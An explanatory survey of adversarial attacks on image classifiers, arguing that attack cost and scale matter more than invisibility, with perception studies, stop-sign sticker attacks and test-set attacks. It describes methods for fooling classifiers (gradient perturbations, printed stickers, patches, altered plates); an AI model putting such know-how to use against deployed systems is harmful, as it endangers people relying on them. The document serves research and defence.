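# Measuring the practical threat of adversarial attacks by visibility, cost and scale

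## Adversarial examples and the invisibility standard

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning system err. The system might be a spam filter, a face-recognition lock, or an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) took a photograph of a panda that a classifier had recognised and added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to see. The classifier then labelled the panda a gibbon.

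Pictures like that one shaped a large research field, in which researchers considered an attack alarming if people could not see it. Critics, including some in the field, reply that real attackers care more about an attack's cost, the skill it requires and how often they can repeat it.

The definition of an adversarial example does not require it to be invisible. The usual wording comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which describes inputs "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted that wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it emphasizes who supplied the input. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a small alteration to an input that the system had handled correctly. The practice is older than the term. Serban, Poll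 and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace it to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by changing the text of e-mails.

### How a restricted attack works

A restricted attack is one whose change to the input, the perturbation, must stay under a set size. The attacker starts with a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Every classifier of this kind comes with a loss function $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model. The attacker leaves the model alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

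$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of amounts added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. The problem is to find the change smaller than $\varepsilon$ that makes the model most wrong.

Finding the exact maximum is hard, but a good approximation takes little computation. The attacker computes the gradient to find whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues then moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) repeated the move in small steps, resetting any pixel that had changed by more than $\varepsilon$ to that limit.

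Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model to explain why such small changes matter. The model multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, an attacker who shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. Doubling the number of pixels therefore doubles the shift in the output, even though each pixel still changes by only $\varepsilon$.

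Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, which researchers call the white-box setting. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and each submission is a query. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual requirement for restricted black-box attacks at between ten thousand and a million queries. The attacker may be able to avoid most of these by building a substitute model and attacking that, since the result often fools the target too.

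### Measuring the size of a change

An Lp norm reduces a list of changes to one number, $\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. Three versions matter here. L0 counts the pixels that differ, although the formula does not literally cover this case. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel.

An example strip of four grey pixels has brightness values of 100, 150, 200 and 50, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The table shows three ways of altering it. In the last row, the whole picture has shifted one pixel to the left, bringing in a neighbouring pixel of brightness 90.

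| Altered strip | Change to each pixel | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 142, 208, 42 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 100, 150, 200, 110 | 0, 0, 0, +60 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 150, 200, 50, 90 | +50, +50, −150, +40 | 4 | about 171 | 150 |

A common limit is 8 out of 255 in the L-infinity norm. Papers usually write it as 8/255, or about 0.03, because they rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of the simple threat models (statements of what an attacker can do) around which the field developed. This limit permits the alternating pattern and forbids the other two alterations. An L0 limit of one pixel would permit only the single bright spot. Sliding the picture changes every pixel in the strip and is a large change in the L2 and L-infinity norms, yet hardly anybody would notice that a photograph had moved by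 one pixel.

### From a convenient limit to a security claim

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their subject was smoothness rather than security: whether a network gives two nearly identical pictures the same answer. They expected networks to do so because a small change "cannot change the object category of an image". To test this, they reversed the formula above, fixing the wrong label they wanted and searching for the smallest change, in L2, that would produce it. They found a close, misclassified neighbour for every sample they tried on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

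The small size of the changes mattered in that experiment because it ruled out ambiguous pictures as an explanation for the network's errors. Szegedy and colleagues also added so much random noise to some handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the network still got 51% right. It got none right when the changes were far smaller but deliberately chosen.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a justification for the limit. Digital images often store brightness in 255 steps and discard anything finer, so they argued that no sensible classifier should change its answer when every pixel has moved by less than one step. The argument is sound, but it covers only changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a limit of 8/255 is eight times that. For handwritten digits, they used a limit of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and justified it instead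 by the fact that people can still read the digits.

The limit's real function was to keep the labels correct. A picture very close to a known panda is still a panda, so a researcher can generate endless new test pictures and mark the model's answers without paying anyone to look at them. Goodfellow and colleagues described training on such pictures as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". They reported that training on altered digits cut one model's error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Rando and colleagues point out that without some limit the task becomes trivial, since an attacker could just swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog.

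Goodfellow co-wrote the 2018 critique, which gives its account of the original intention some authority. According to Gilmer and colleagues, he and his co-authors meant the norm ball, the set of all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the original, as a toy problem. Evaluation would be easy, and they hoped the solution would carry over to harder problems. It mostly did not, and the best defences, which were trained directly against the chosen norm, gave little protection against other kinds of change.

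Meanwhile, the toy problem had started to appear in security arguments. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in their abstract that a human observer may not notice the changes at all, and that adversarial examples "pose security concerns". They based the concern not on invisibility but on the possibility that an attacker might not need access to the model. They also printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone, and found that many still fooled the classifier. But they still limited the changes by what people could see, keeping $\varepsilon$ at 16 out of 255 or below because people would see such changes as slight noise, if they saw them at all.

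Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took the largest step. They wrote the defender's task as a contest:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$, and the defender picks model parameters $\theta$ that keep the average loss low. They chose $S$ to capture "perceptual similarity between images" and used an L-infinity ball for it. In their abstract, they promise "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". The body of the paper supports a narrower guarantee, that no attack *in $S$* will succeed if the loss is small for every change in $S$. This does not cover an adversary who shifts the image by a pixel. They left better notions of perceptual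 similarity to future work.

By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had listed well over fifty defence papers that followed the same rules. Many of these papers cited the invisibility of the changes as a specific security weakness. Serban and colleagues saw the same pattern and objected that a machine cannot distinguish a large change from a small one, and that in most deployments nobody is watching.

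### Two assumptions behind one number

Using a norm to measure danger assumes that people will not notice a change with a small norm, and that a change people do not notice is dangerous. These assumptions are easy to confuse because both involve a person looking at a picture, but they need different evidence. An experiment with volunteers can test the first. The second depends on who the attacker is, what they want and who is trying to stop them, so testing volunteers' eyesight cannot settle it.

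Replacing the norm with a better model of human vision would therefore repair only half of the argument, as research on unrestricted attacks shows. These attacks have no norm limit, so they may recolour part of a picture, stick a patch on an object or change the lighting. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) still includes invisibility in its definition, which requires that people rate the altered picture as looking no more modified than genuine ones, within a set tolerance. None of the six attacks tested on 346 participants met this requirement. The requirement is also looser than the word "imperceptible" suggests. A person would miss an imperceptible change even with the original alongside, whereas a picture judged on its own only has to be non-suspicious, meaning that a person would accept it as an ordinary input.

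By contrast, Cao and colleagues say the norm limit guarantees that humans can't see the perturbation, which somewhat overstates what the limit does. They then ask whether invisibility matters much to the threat.

There is a decent case for testing within a norm ball. Rando and colleagues call resistance to small changes a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, meaning that a classifier that fails the test has a genuine fault, but one that passes may still be easy to fool in other ways. They add that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. That is a good reason to keep running the test, but not to rank one attack above another because its norm is smaller. The size of the change hardly matters for language models, since a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt looked like, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything.

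### What an attacker is free to do

Gilmer and colleagues proposed starting from the attacker's situation instead. They distinguished five kinds of freedom an attacker might have, based on whether the attacker must start from a given input and what the result must preserve.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes that a person cannot detect even beside the original | The altered panda photograph |
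| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Any input that a person would take for a real one | A banned visitor in disguise walks past face-recognition cameras and guards who do not know the face |
| Content-constrained | Any input that carries a required message or function | An author of malicious software rewrites it to escape a detector, but it must still run |
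| Unconstrained | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The panda image is a laboratory demonstration. It stands in for a real case because Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service where attackers needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. They did grant that a subtler attack may go undetected for longer or be easier to deny afterwards, so subtlety is an advantage that an attacker can trade against others.

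The people in these examples also play different roles. Viewers of the pirated match are on the attacker's side and will tolerate an ugly border around the picture. The guards oppose the attacker, but they are looking for odd behaviour and have no original image to compare with. The phone thief has no audience. Without the guards, the banned visitor's problem would also be unconstrained, even with the same cameras and software. How much visibility matters therefore depends partly on staffing, which the altered image doesn't show.

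### Risk, cost and scale

Risk depends on how likely someone is to carry out an attack and succeed, and on how much harm the attack does. Visibility can affect the likelihood of success where a person is watching, but it has much less effect on whether anyone attempts the attack. That decision depends on the attack cost, which is the money, time, skill, equipment and queries the attacker spends, plus any payoff lost by altering the input. For example, a spammer who garbles an advertisement to evade filters may also make it unrecognisable to customers.

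Scalability is how slowly the total attack cost grows as the number of targets grows. An attack that needs a hundred thousand fresh queries for each picture scales badly, because the thousandth picture takes as many queries as the first. A universal attack scales better because one perturbation or setting works on many inputs without being recomputed. Mass production is the narrower ability to make many working adversarial examples quickly, at little cost for each further copy. Cao and colleagues treat it as one of the measures that should replace invisibility. An attack can be easy to mass-produce and still scale badly. A thousand adversarial stickers can be printed in an afternoon, but if each one has to go on a different road sign, somebody still has to visit a thousand signs to place them.

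## Image classifiers and what people notice

A norm limit can fail as a guide to what people notice. It can rule out a change that nobody would see, such as the one-pixel shift, or allow one that people spot at once. Simple arithmetic explains the first failure, but researchers needed volunteers to demonstrate the second.

### A photograph moved by one pixel

A norm compares the pixel at each position with whatever occupies that position afterwards. When a picture slides one pixel to the left, each pixel gives way to its right-hand neighbour, so the change at position $i$ is

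$$\delta_i = x_{i+1} - x_i$$

The L-infinity size of the shift is therefore the largest brightness step between two neighbours in a row. In the four-pixel strip this was 150, the drop from 200 to 50. A limit of 8 would permit the shift only in a picture where no pixel differed from its right-hand neighbour by more than 8, which rules out almost any photograph with a sharp edge. L2 combines all the steps, so it grows with the amount of detail. L0 counts the pixels that differ from their neighbours at all, and in a textured photograph that is nearly all of them. (A flat cartoon would score low on L0, but its outlines would still produce a large L-infinity.)

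*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two similar cases, small pictures of a dog and a horse that other researchers had moved and rotated slightly. A classifier then labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each picture had changed. The L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range, about 28 times the common limit of 8/255.

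Raising the limit would not solve the problem, because a limit loose enough to allow the shifted dog would also allow any picture to be replaced with uniform grey. That replacement changes each pixel's brightness by at most half the full range.

In the opinion paper *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) describes slightly shifted or rotated images as almost indistinguishable from the originals to humans. He did not measure this, but anyone with a photo editor can check it.

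### Small changes that alter what people see

To test the opposite failure, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants. They showed separate groups different versions of the same pictures and asked each person to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. If the groups disagreed about what a picture contained, its versions could not look alike. They avoided asking for similarity ratings because two pictures can be similar in many ways.

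One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw ordinary adversarial examples made to fool only a neural network, and the last saw pictures altered to fool both the network and people. The changes in the last two groups' pictures were about the same size in the chosen norm. For handwritten digits, a member of the team edited each picture by hand while watching the network's output, and changed as few pixels as possible. For photographs, an algorithm kept the changes within the norm's limit while lowering the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two pictures.

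| Norm and size of change | Pictures | Correct labels, unaltered | Correct labels, altered to fool the network | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | Small colour photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 of the brightness range | Small colour photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

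Guessing at random among ten labels would give 10% correct, so a score of 3% means people read the edited digits as other digits. They were nearly as confident as the people who saw the originals, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47.

People would have rejected the label copied from the original for nearly all of the hand-edited digits, so a classifier that learned to keep that label would be learning to disagree with them. This undermines the practical case for the limit as well as the perceptual one.

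Sharif and colleagues caution that published attacks may well be imperceptible, and their experiment does not show otherwise. For two of the three norms, people labelled ordinary adversarial examples about as well as the originals. Attack algorithms search for changes that make a network misclassify an image, and usually nothing in the search favours changes that also confuse people. The limits on the size of the changes were also fairly generous. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and the researchers chose the L2 limit themselves because they had found no published figure for what people can see. They concede that tighter limits might have made it impossible to fool people.

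### The point at which people notice

People may notice that a picture has changed long before they mistake a cat for a dog. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured when people first notice a change. They had surveyed 32 recent papers and found that 27 used pixel norms to measure imperceptibility. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

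The researchers enrolled 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change to it one step at a time. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original, which they could go back to for comparison. Each photograph was tested with ten kinds of change. Eight were simple patterns that altered anywhere from one colour value to all 268,203 in the picture, and two came from standard attacks on a classifier.

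If a distance measure matched human perception, these "just noticeable" pictures would all lie equally far from the original, whatever the kind of change. Sen and colleagues therefore divided the largest such distance by the smallest:

$$\hat{\kappa}(d) = \frac{\max_v\, d(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}{\min_v\, d(x_0 + a_v v,\; x_0)}$$

Here $x_0$ is the original, $v$ is a kind of change, $a_v$ is the strength at which people notice it and $d$ is the distance measure under test. A perfect measure would score 1. The scores in the table are based on the median participant and exclude trials in which people gave up without noticing anything.

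| Distance measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, the sum of all changes | 73,853 | 499,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| SSIM, subtracted from 1 | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| L2 between the final internal layers of a neural network | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The L1 scores are so large partly because of the experiment's design. Changing a single colour value could give a distance of at most 128 here, while changing every value by one step gives 268,203. The score depends only on the two most extreme kinds of change, so it is a poor guide to how badly a measure does on a typical attack. Still, even L-infinity, the most common choice, was off by a factor of about 14, and testing more kinds of change could only have raised the scores. A second calculation, which included the trials where people gave up, produced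 one score as low as 5.7, for L3 on the macaw.

Sen and colleagues show how an L-infinity limit of 8 out of 255 can exclude attacks that people don't notice. They changed a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels in the centre of the cat photograph. The classifier began to label the cat a lynx when the change reached 20, but people did not notice the change until it reached 35. A defender who planned only for changes up to 8 would have ignored all the successful, unnoticed changes from 20 up to 35. Sen and colleagues call this a type I error, meaning that the change exceeds the norm limit but people cannot see it.

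The panda showed the reverse, as people noticed changes made by the fast gradient sign method, which alters every pixel at once, at 4. Changes from 4 up to the limit of 8 are type II errors, meaning that the limit permits them although people can see them. No single limit would correct both cases, because it would have to be above 20 for the cat and below 4 for the panda.

The harm from each error depends on who, if anyone, inspects the image. Sen and colleagues say that defending against visible changes wastes resources on "fictitious threats", because a human inspector would catch them. This is true only if there is an inspector, and their experiment could not establish that. They also acknowledge that a real inspector may have no original to compare with. Someone who sees only the altered panda might accept it at a strength well above 4.

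### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

SSIM was an obvious candidate to replace the norm because its designers intended it to reflect how people judge image quality. It did badly in Sen and colleagues' test, and Sharif and colleagues had already found cases where it failed. The slightly moved horse scored only 0.36 against its original, where 1 means identical. A photograph of the actress Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with the actor Daniel Craig's face, but only 0.87 against a copy with some random noise added.

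Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried a measure that other researchers had built from neural networks, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). The calculation starts by feeding both pictures to an image-classification network and recording its activations, the numbers it computes at several layers on the way to an answer. It then rescales those numbers, partly so that large layers do not swamp small ones, and takes the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists:

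$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The function $\phi$ turns a picture into its list of rescaled activations. The formula is still an L2 norm, but it compares features the network extracts from the pictures, such as edges and textures, instead of their pixels.

To check LPIPS against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. L2 distance matched people's answers less closely than LPIPS did, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

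In the same data, people called 39% of the pairs different at the common L-infinity limit of 8 out of 255, compared with 4.1% of pairs that were identical. The figure fell to 11% at a limit of 4 and 7% at a limit of 2. So the usual limit allows many changes that people can detect at a brief glance, at least when they have just seen the original and know to look for a difference.

The correlation of 0.94 seems to conflict with the poor scores Sen and colleagues found for a network-based distance. This may be partly because Sen and colleagues used only the network's last internal layer, whereas LPIPS uses several. They also scored the worst disagreement between kinds of change, while Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages. A measure can be right on average about seven families of attack and still be badly wrong about particular pictures, which an attacker can look for.

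The new distance improved defence against attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier against attacks within an LPIPS limit and tested it on five other kinds, including recolouring and slight warping. It withstood all five on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for the better of two classifiers trained within norm limits. However, its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% after ordinary training. Their own strongest attack then cut that classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. They describe the attack as "remaining imperceptible", which overstates the result, since people judged the original and altered pictures to be different in 27% of pairs at the same limit.

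Some attacks fall outside a limit on perceptual distance, however accurate the measure. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous printed design that an attacker places in a scene. Borji gives the example of a sticker that, placed next to a banana, makes a classifier report a toaster. Anyone can see the sticker and still recognise the banana. An accurate perceptual distance should be large in this case, so a defence built around small distances offers no assurance against it. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this and leave patches to the broader category of unrestricted attacks.

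### Attacks that claim to look natural

Patches are openly visible, but many other unrestricted attacks are designed to go unnoticed. They use changes that people might accept as natural, such as a wall in a different colour. The 2019 version of the paper on one such attack, cAdv, described its changes as "Big but Imperceptible" in the title. In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues tested such claims by showing people each picture without its original.

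Volunteers first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could tell edited photographs from untouched ones. Each then rated 106 pictures on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fifty were genuine, fifty were produced by a single attack and six were attention checks. Between 50 and 74 of the 346 participants rated each attack.

Fazlija and colleagues required positive evidence that an attack's altered pictures were rated, on average, within 0.2 points of genuine ones. An ordinary test for a difference between the two sets of ratings could have let an attack pass simply because too few people took part. The researchers chose the 0.2-point margin after repeatedly resampling their data to see how much the average rating for genuine pictures varied by chance.

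The tests covered three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps. The last column below shows how often each attack succeeded against a classifier already trained against norm-limited attacks.

| Attack | Method | Average rating, genuine pictures | Average rating, altered pictures | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
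| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 0.92 | −1.06 | 14% |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colouring model | 0.92 | −1.67 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours regions using colours from real scenes | 1.03 | −1.69 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Steers a diffusion model with a norm-limited attack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Generates pictures close in meaning to the original | 0.59 | −0.52 | 8% |
| ACA | Alters a compressed form of the picture and rebuilds it | 0.72 | −1.16 | 43% |

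AdvPP came closest of the six to passing, but its gap of 1.11 points was more than five times the margin. AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the genuine pictures, which received lower ratings in those two experiments than in the others.

Participants in the test knew they were looking for edits and had just seen examples, so they were far more alert than a passer-by. The classifier was also harder to fool than most, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that this may have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than those their designers had shown. The results are good evidence that people can spot the attacks when they look for them, but much weaker evidence that people would notice them while doing something else.

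Automated scoring was a poor substitute for the volunteers' judgments. NCF scored best overall on seven standard measures of image quality, which compare whole collections of pictures rather than individual pairs, although people found its pictures the least convincing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text, gave negative ratings to 95% of NCF's pictures but only 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot.

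NCF also had the highest success rate against the classifier. Its garish colours are a serious handicap if someone checks every picture before the classifier's answer takes effect, but don't matter if nobody does. Sharif and colleagues assume that somebody is watching. They argue that adversarial examples are dangerous because people fail to recognise them, and that guards can detain a traveller whose disguise they notice. Borji replies that a system handling millions of images cannot have a person checking each one, and that an attacker can wait until nobody is looking. More accurate measurements of human vision would not settle this disagreement.

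## Road signs and the attacker's easier options

Drivers glance at road signs but hardly ever inspect them. An attacker who alters a stop sign therefore doesn't have to hide the change, as long as it looks like something drivers are used to seeing.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a classifier to label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They shaped the stickers to resemble graffiti, so the changes were plainly visible but didn't look suspicious. A pattern as faint as the one added to the panda image would have been a poor choice because a camera on the road might not pick it up.

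A sign's appearance also changes with distance, angle and light, so a pattern tuned to one photograph may fail on the next. The researchers' method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for one pattern that works across many photographs:

$$\underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\right]$$

The last term is the average loss $J$ for the label the attacker wants, $y^*$, over photographs $x_i$ of the sign. Some were real photographs taken in different conditions, and others were copies that the researchers had cropped, brightened or distorted. $T_i$ turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign in each one. The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The norm remains only as a penalty, with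 a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker sets. To choose where to put the stickers, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change on the few spots where it has most effect.

They tested the results on two classifiers they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs swapped in because the team had no German ones to photograph. They took still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. For the moving test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the sign as the chosen speed limit.

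| Alteration | Classifier | Success, still photographs | Success, video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of the whole sign, with subtle changes | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

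The subtlest alteration also worked best, but it requires the attacker to print a poster the size of the sign. A few stickers take less work but are easier to see.

Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both classifiers, and they cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The stickers still produced some wrong label in at least 90% of cases, which could be dangerous enough. A car also needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in a wide scene before labelling it. Lu and colleagues tested detectors using data that Eykholt's team had shared, and reported their finding in the title of their 2017 paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt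 and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of RP2 could fool a detector.

### Knocking the sign over

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which applies even if the stickers work perfectly. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning. These methods also work in any light and from any angle, whereas a sticker attack must be carefully designed to do so. Serban and colleagues agree that removing or obscuring the sign is easier. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blogger's response to the critique, suggests dangling a fake tree branch in front of the sign.

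Gilmer and colleagues say that knocking over a stop sign would succeed 100% of the time. They didn't test this on a car, and a car that had the junction stored on a map might still stop. But their argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even without an attacker, a self-driving car has to safely handle signs blown over by the wind, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that can cope with a missing stop sign has some protection against stickers that keep it from recognising one.

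Stickers have one advantage over a bag, which is that they can last longer. Human drivers miss a covered sign too, so somebody is likely to report it within hours. A sign that just looks vandalised still works for people, so it could stay up for months, misleading only machines. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtler attacks last longer, but an attacker who cannot get an invisible change to work can still try a visible one.

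### Number plates, cheques and malware

Researchers had used the stop sign and other scenarios to justify defences against small changes. Gilmer and colleagues examined several of the others and asked whether a motivated attacker would really choose that method.

One proposed attack alters a number plate so that traffic cameras misread it. The driver would have some reason to keep the change subtle, since police who stop the car for something else might notice it. But people can review the photographs, and anyone fined by mistake can contest the fine, so a person may still end up reading the plate correctly. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs defeats both the software and the reviewer, and mud might work as well.

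Another proposed attack alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. An invisible change puts the attacker at a disadvantage here, because the true amount remains legible. A bank teller who looks at the cheque will spot the discrepancy and the bank will reverse the payment, whereas a traditional forgery might fool the teller.

Malware writers have even less reason to keep their changes small. Two defence papers assumed that they would alter only a few of the features a detector examines. In practice, they can rewrite anything as long as the program still works, and some already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it.

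Gilmer and colleagues therefore found no real case that required an indistinguishable change, though this doesn't prove that none exists. They describe their scenarios as sketches and a "cursory" first step, and they acknowledge that a realistic case may yet turn up. Still, anyone who claims that small changes are a security threat should have to supply one.

### Trying ordinary inputs until one fails

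An attacker who may choose any input might not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for a mistake. (A test set is the collection of labelled examples on which researchers measure a model's accuracy.) If the model errs on a fraction $e$ of ordinary inputs, the chance of finding at least one error in $n$ independent tries is

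$$1-(1-e)^n$$

and the average number of tries before the first error is $1/e$. The classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against perceptual attacks got 27.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 10.9% after ordinary training. An attacker picking pictures at random would need fewer than four tries on average against the defended classifier and about nine against the undefended one. By this measure, the defence made the attacker's job easier. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven defence papers whose methods increased errors on ordinary inputs in the same way.

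Members of the public were already doing something similar for fun with "Not Hotdog", a phone app that identified whether a photograph showed a hot dog. People posted its mistakes on Twitter. It had labelled a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume as hot dogs. None of these people needed to know how the app worked. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* concludes that anyone protecting a model should worry about "an army of internet trolls" before sophisticated adversaries.

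The attack suits an attacker who will accept any error, but not a pirate who wants to stream a particular boxing match and cannot swap it for another video. It also works only if failed attempts have few consequences. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited image, in which case the attacker could not make even four attempts.

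### Digits with altered backgrounds

Gilmer and colleagues tested how a good defence would cope with an attacker who ignored subtlety. They used the best available defence for handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range in the L-infinity norm. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. The experiment dropped the limit and required only that people could still read the digit. It stood in for a harasser trying to get compromising pictures of somebody past a social media filter, where the victim has to remain recognisable but the picture can otherwise change.

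The researchers defined the foreground as every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and let the attack change all other pixels without limit. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They call this unsurprising, since nobody had designed the defence for such changes. Loosening the norm limit would not help, because it would also allow changes that turn one digit into another.

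Their second, cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and tried again if the classifier still gave the right answer. It used no information about the model or its training data, and it found an error in a median of 6 queries. Cao and colleagues estimate that restricted black-box attacks usually need at least ten thousand queries, although most of those attacks are tested on harder images than handwritten digits.

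### Small changes as a research problem

Ian Goodfellow disagreed with part of the critique he had co-written. His co-authors had argued that a classifier which makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. In a subsection under his own name, Goodfellow replied that security depends on whether attackers can easily find errors and repeat them, and whether the same errors occur in other models. He considered the number of possible errors usually irrelevant.

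His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces one altered picture for each original and each limit on the change. These pictures are such a tiny share of all possible pictures that random guessing would almost never hit one. Yet the attacker knows how to compute them, and most undefended models get them wrong. Another result in the same paper supports his point. On one artificial dataset, attackers could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one ordinary input in a hundred million, a rate too low for the test set attack to be practical.

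Goodfellow also has an answer to the complaint that defences increase ordinary errors. Suppose that attackers supply a share $p$ of the inputs, and that a model has accuracy $A$ on ordinary inputs and $R$ on attacked ones. Its overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)A + pR$$

A defence is worth having when $p$ is large enough for the gain in $R$ to outweigh the loss in $A$. In the paper's example, one defended model does better than the undefended one when attackers supply at least 7.1% of inputs, or about one in fourteen. A second defended model is never the best of the three. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and covers only the attack used in the test. For road signs, it would give little support for the first defence unless missing an attacked sign were far worse than missing an ordinary one, because nobody expects vandals to alter one sign in fourteen.

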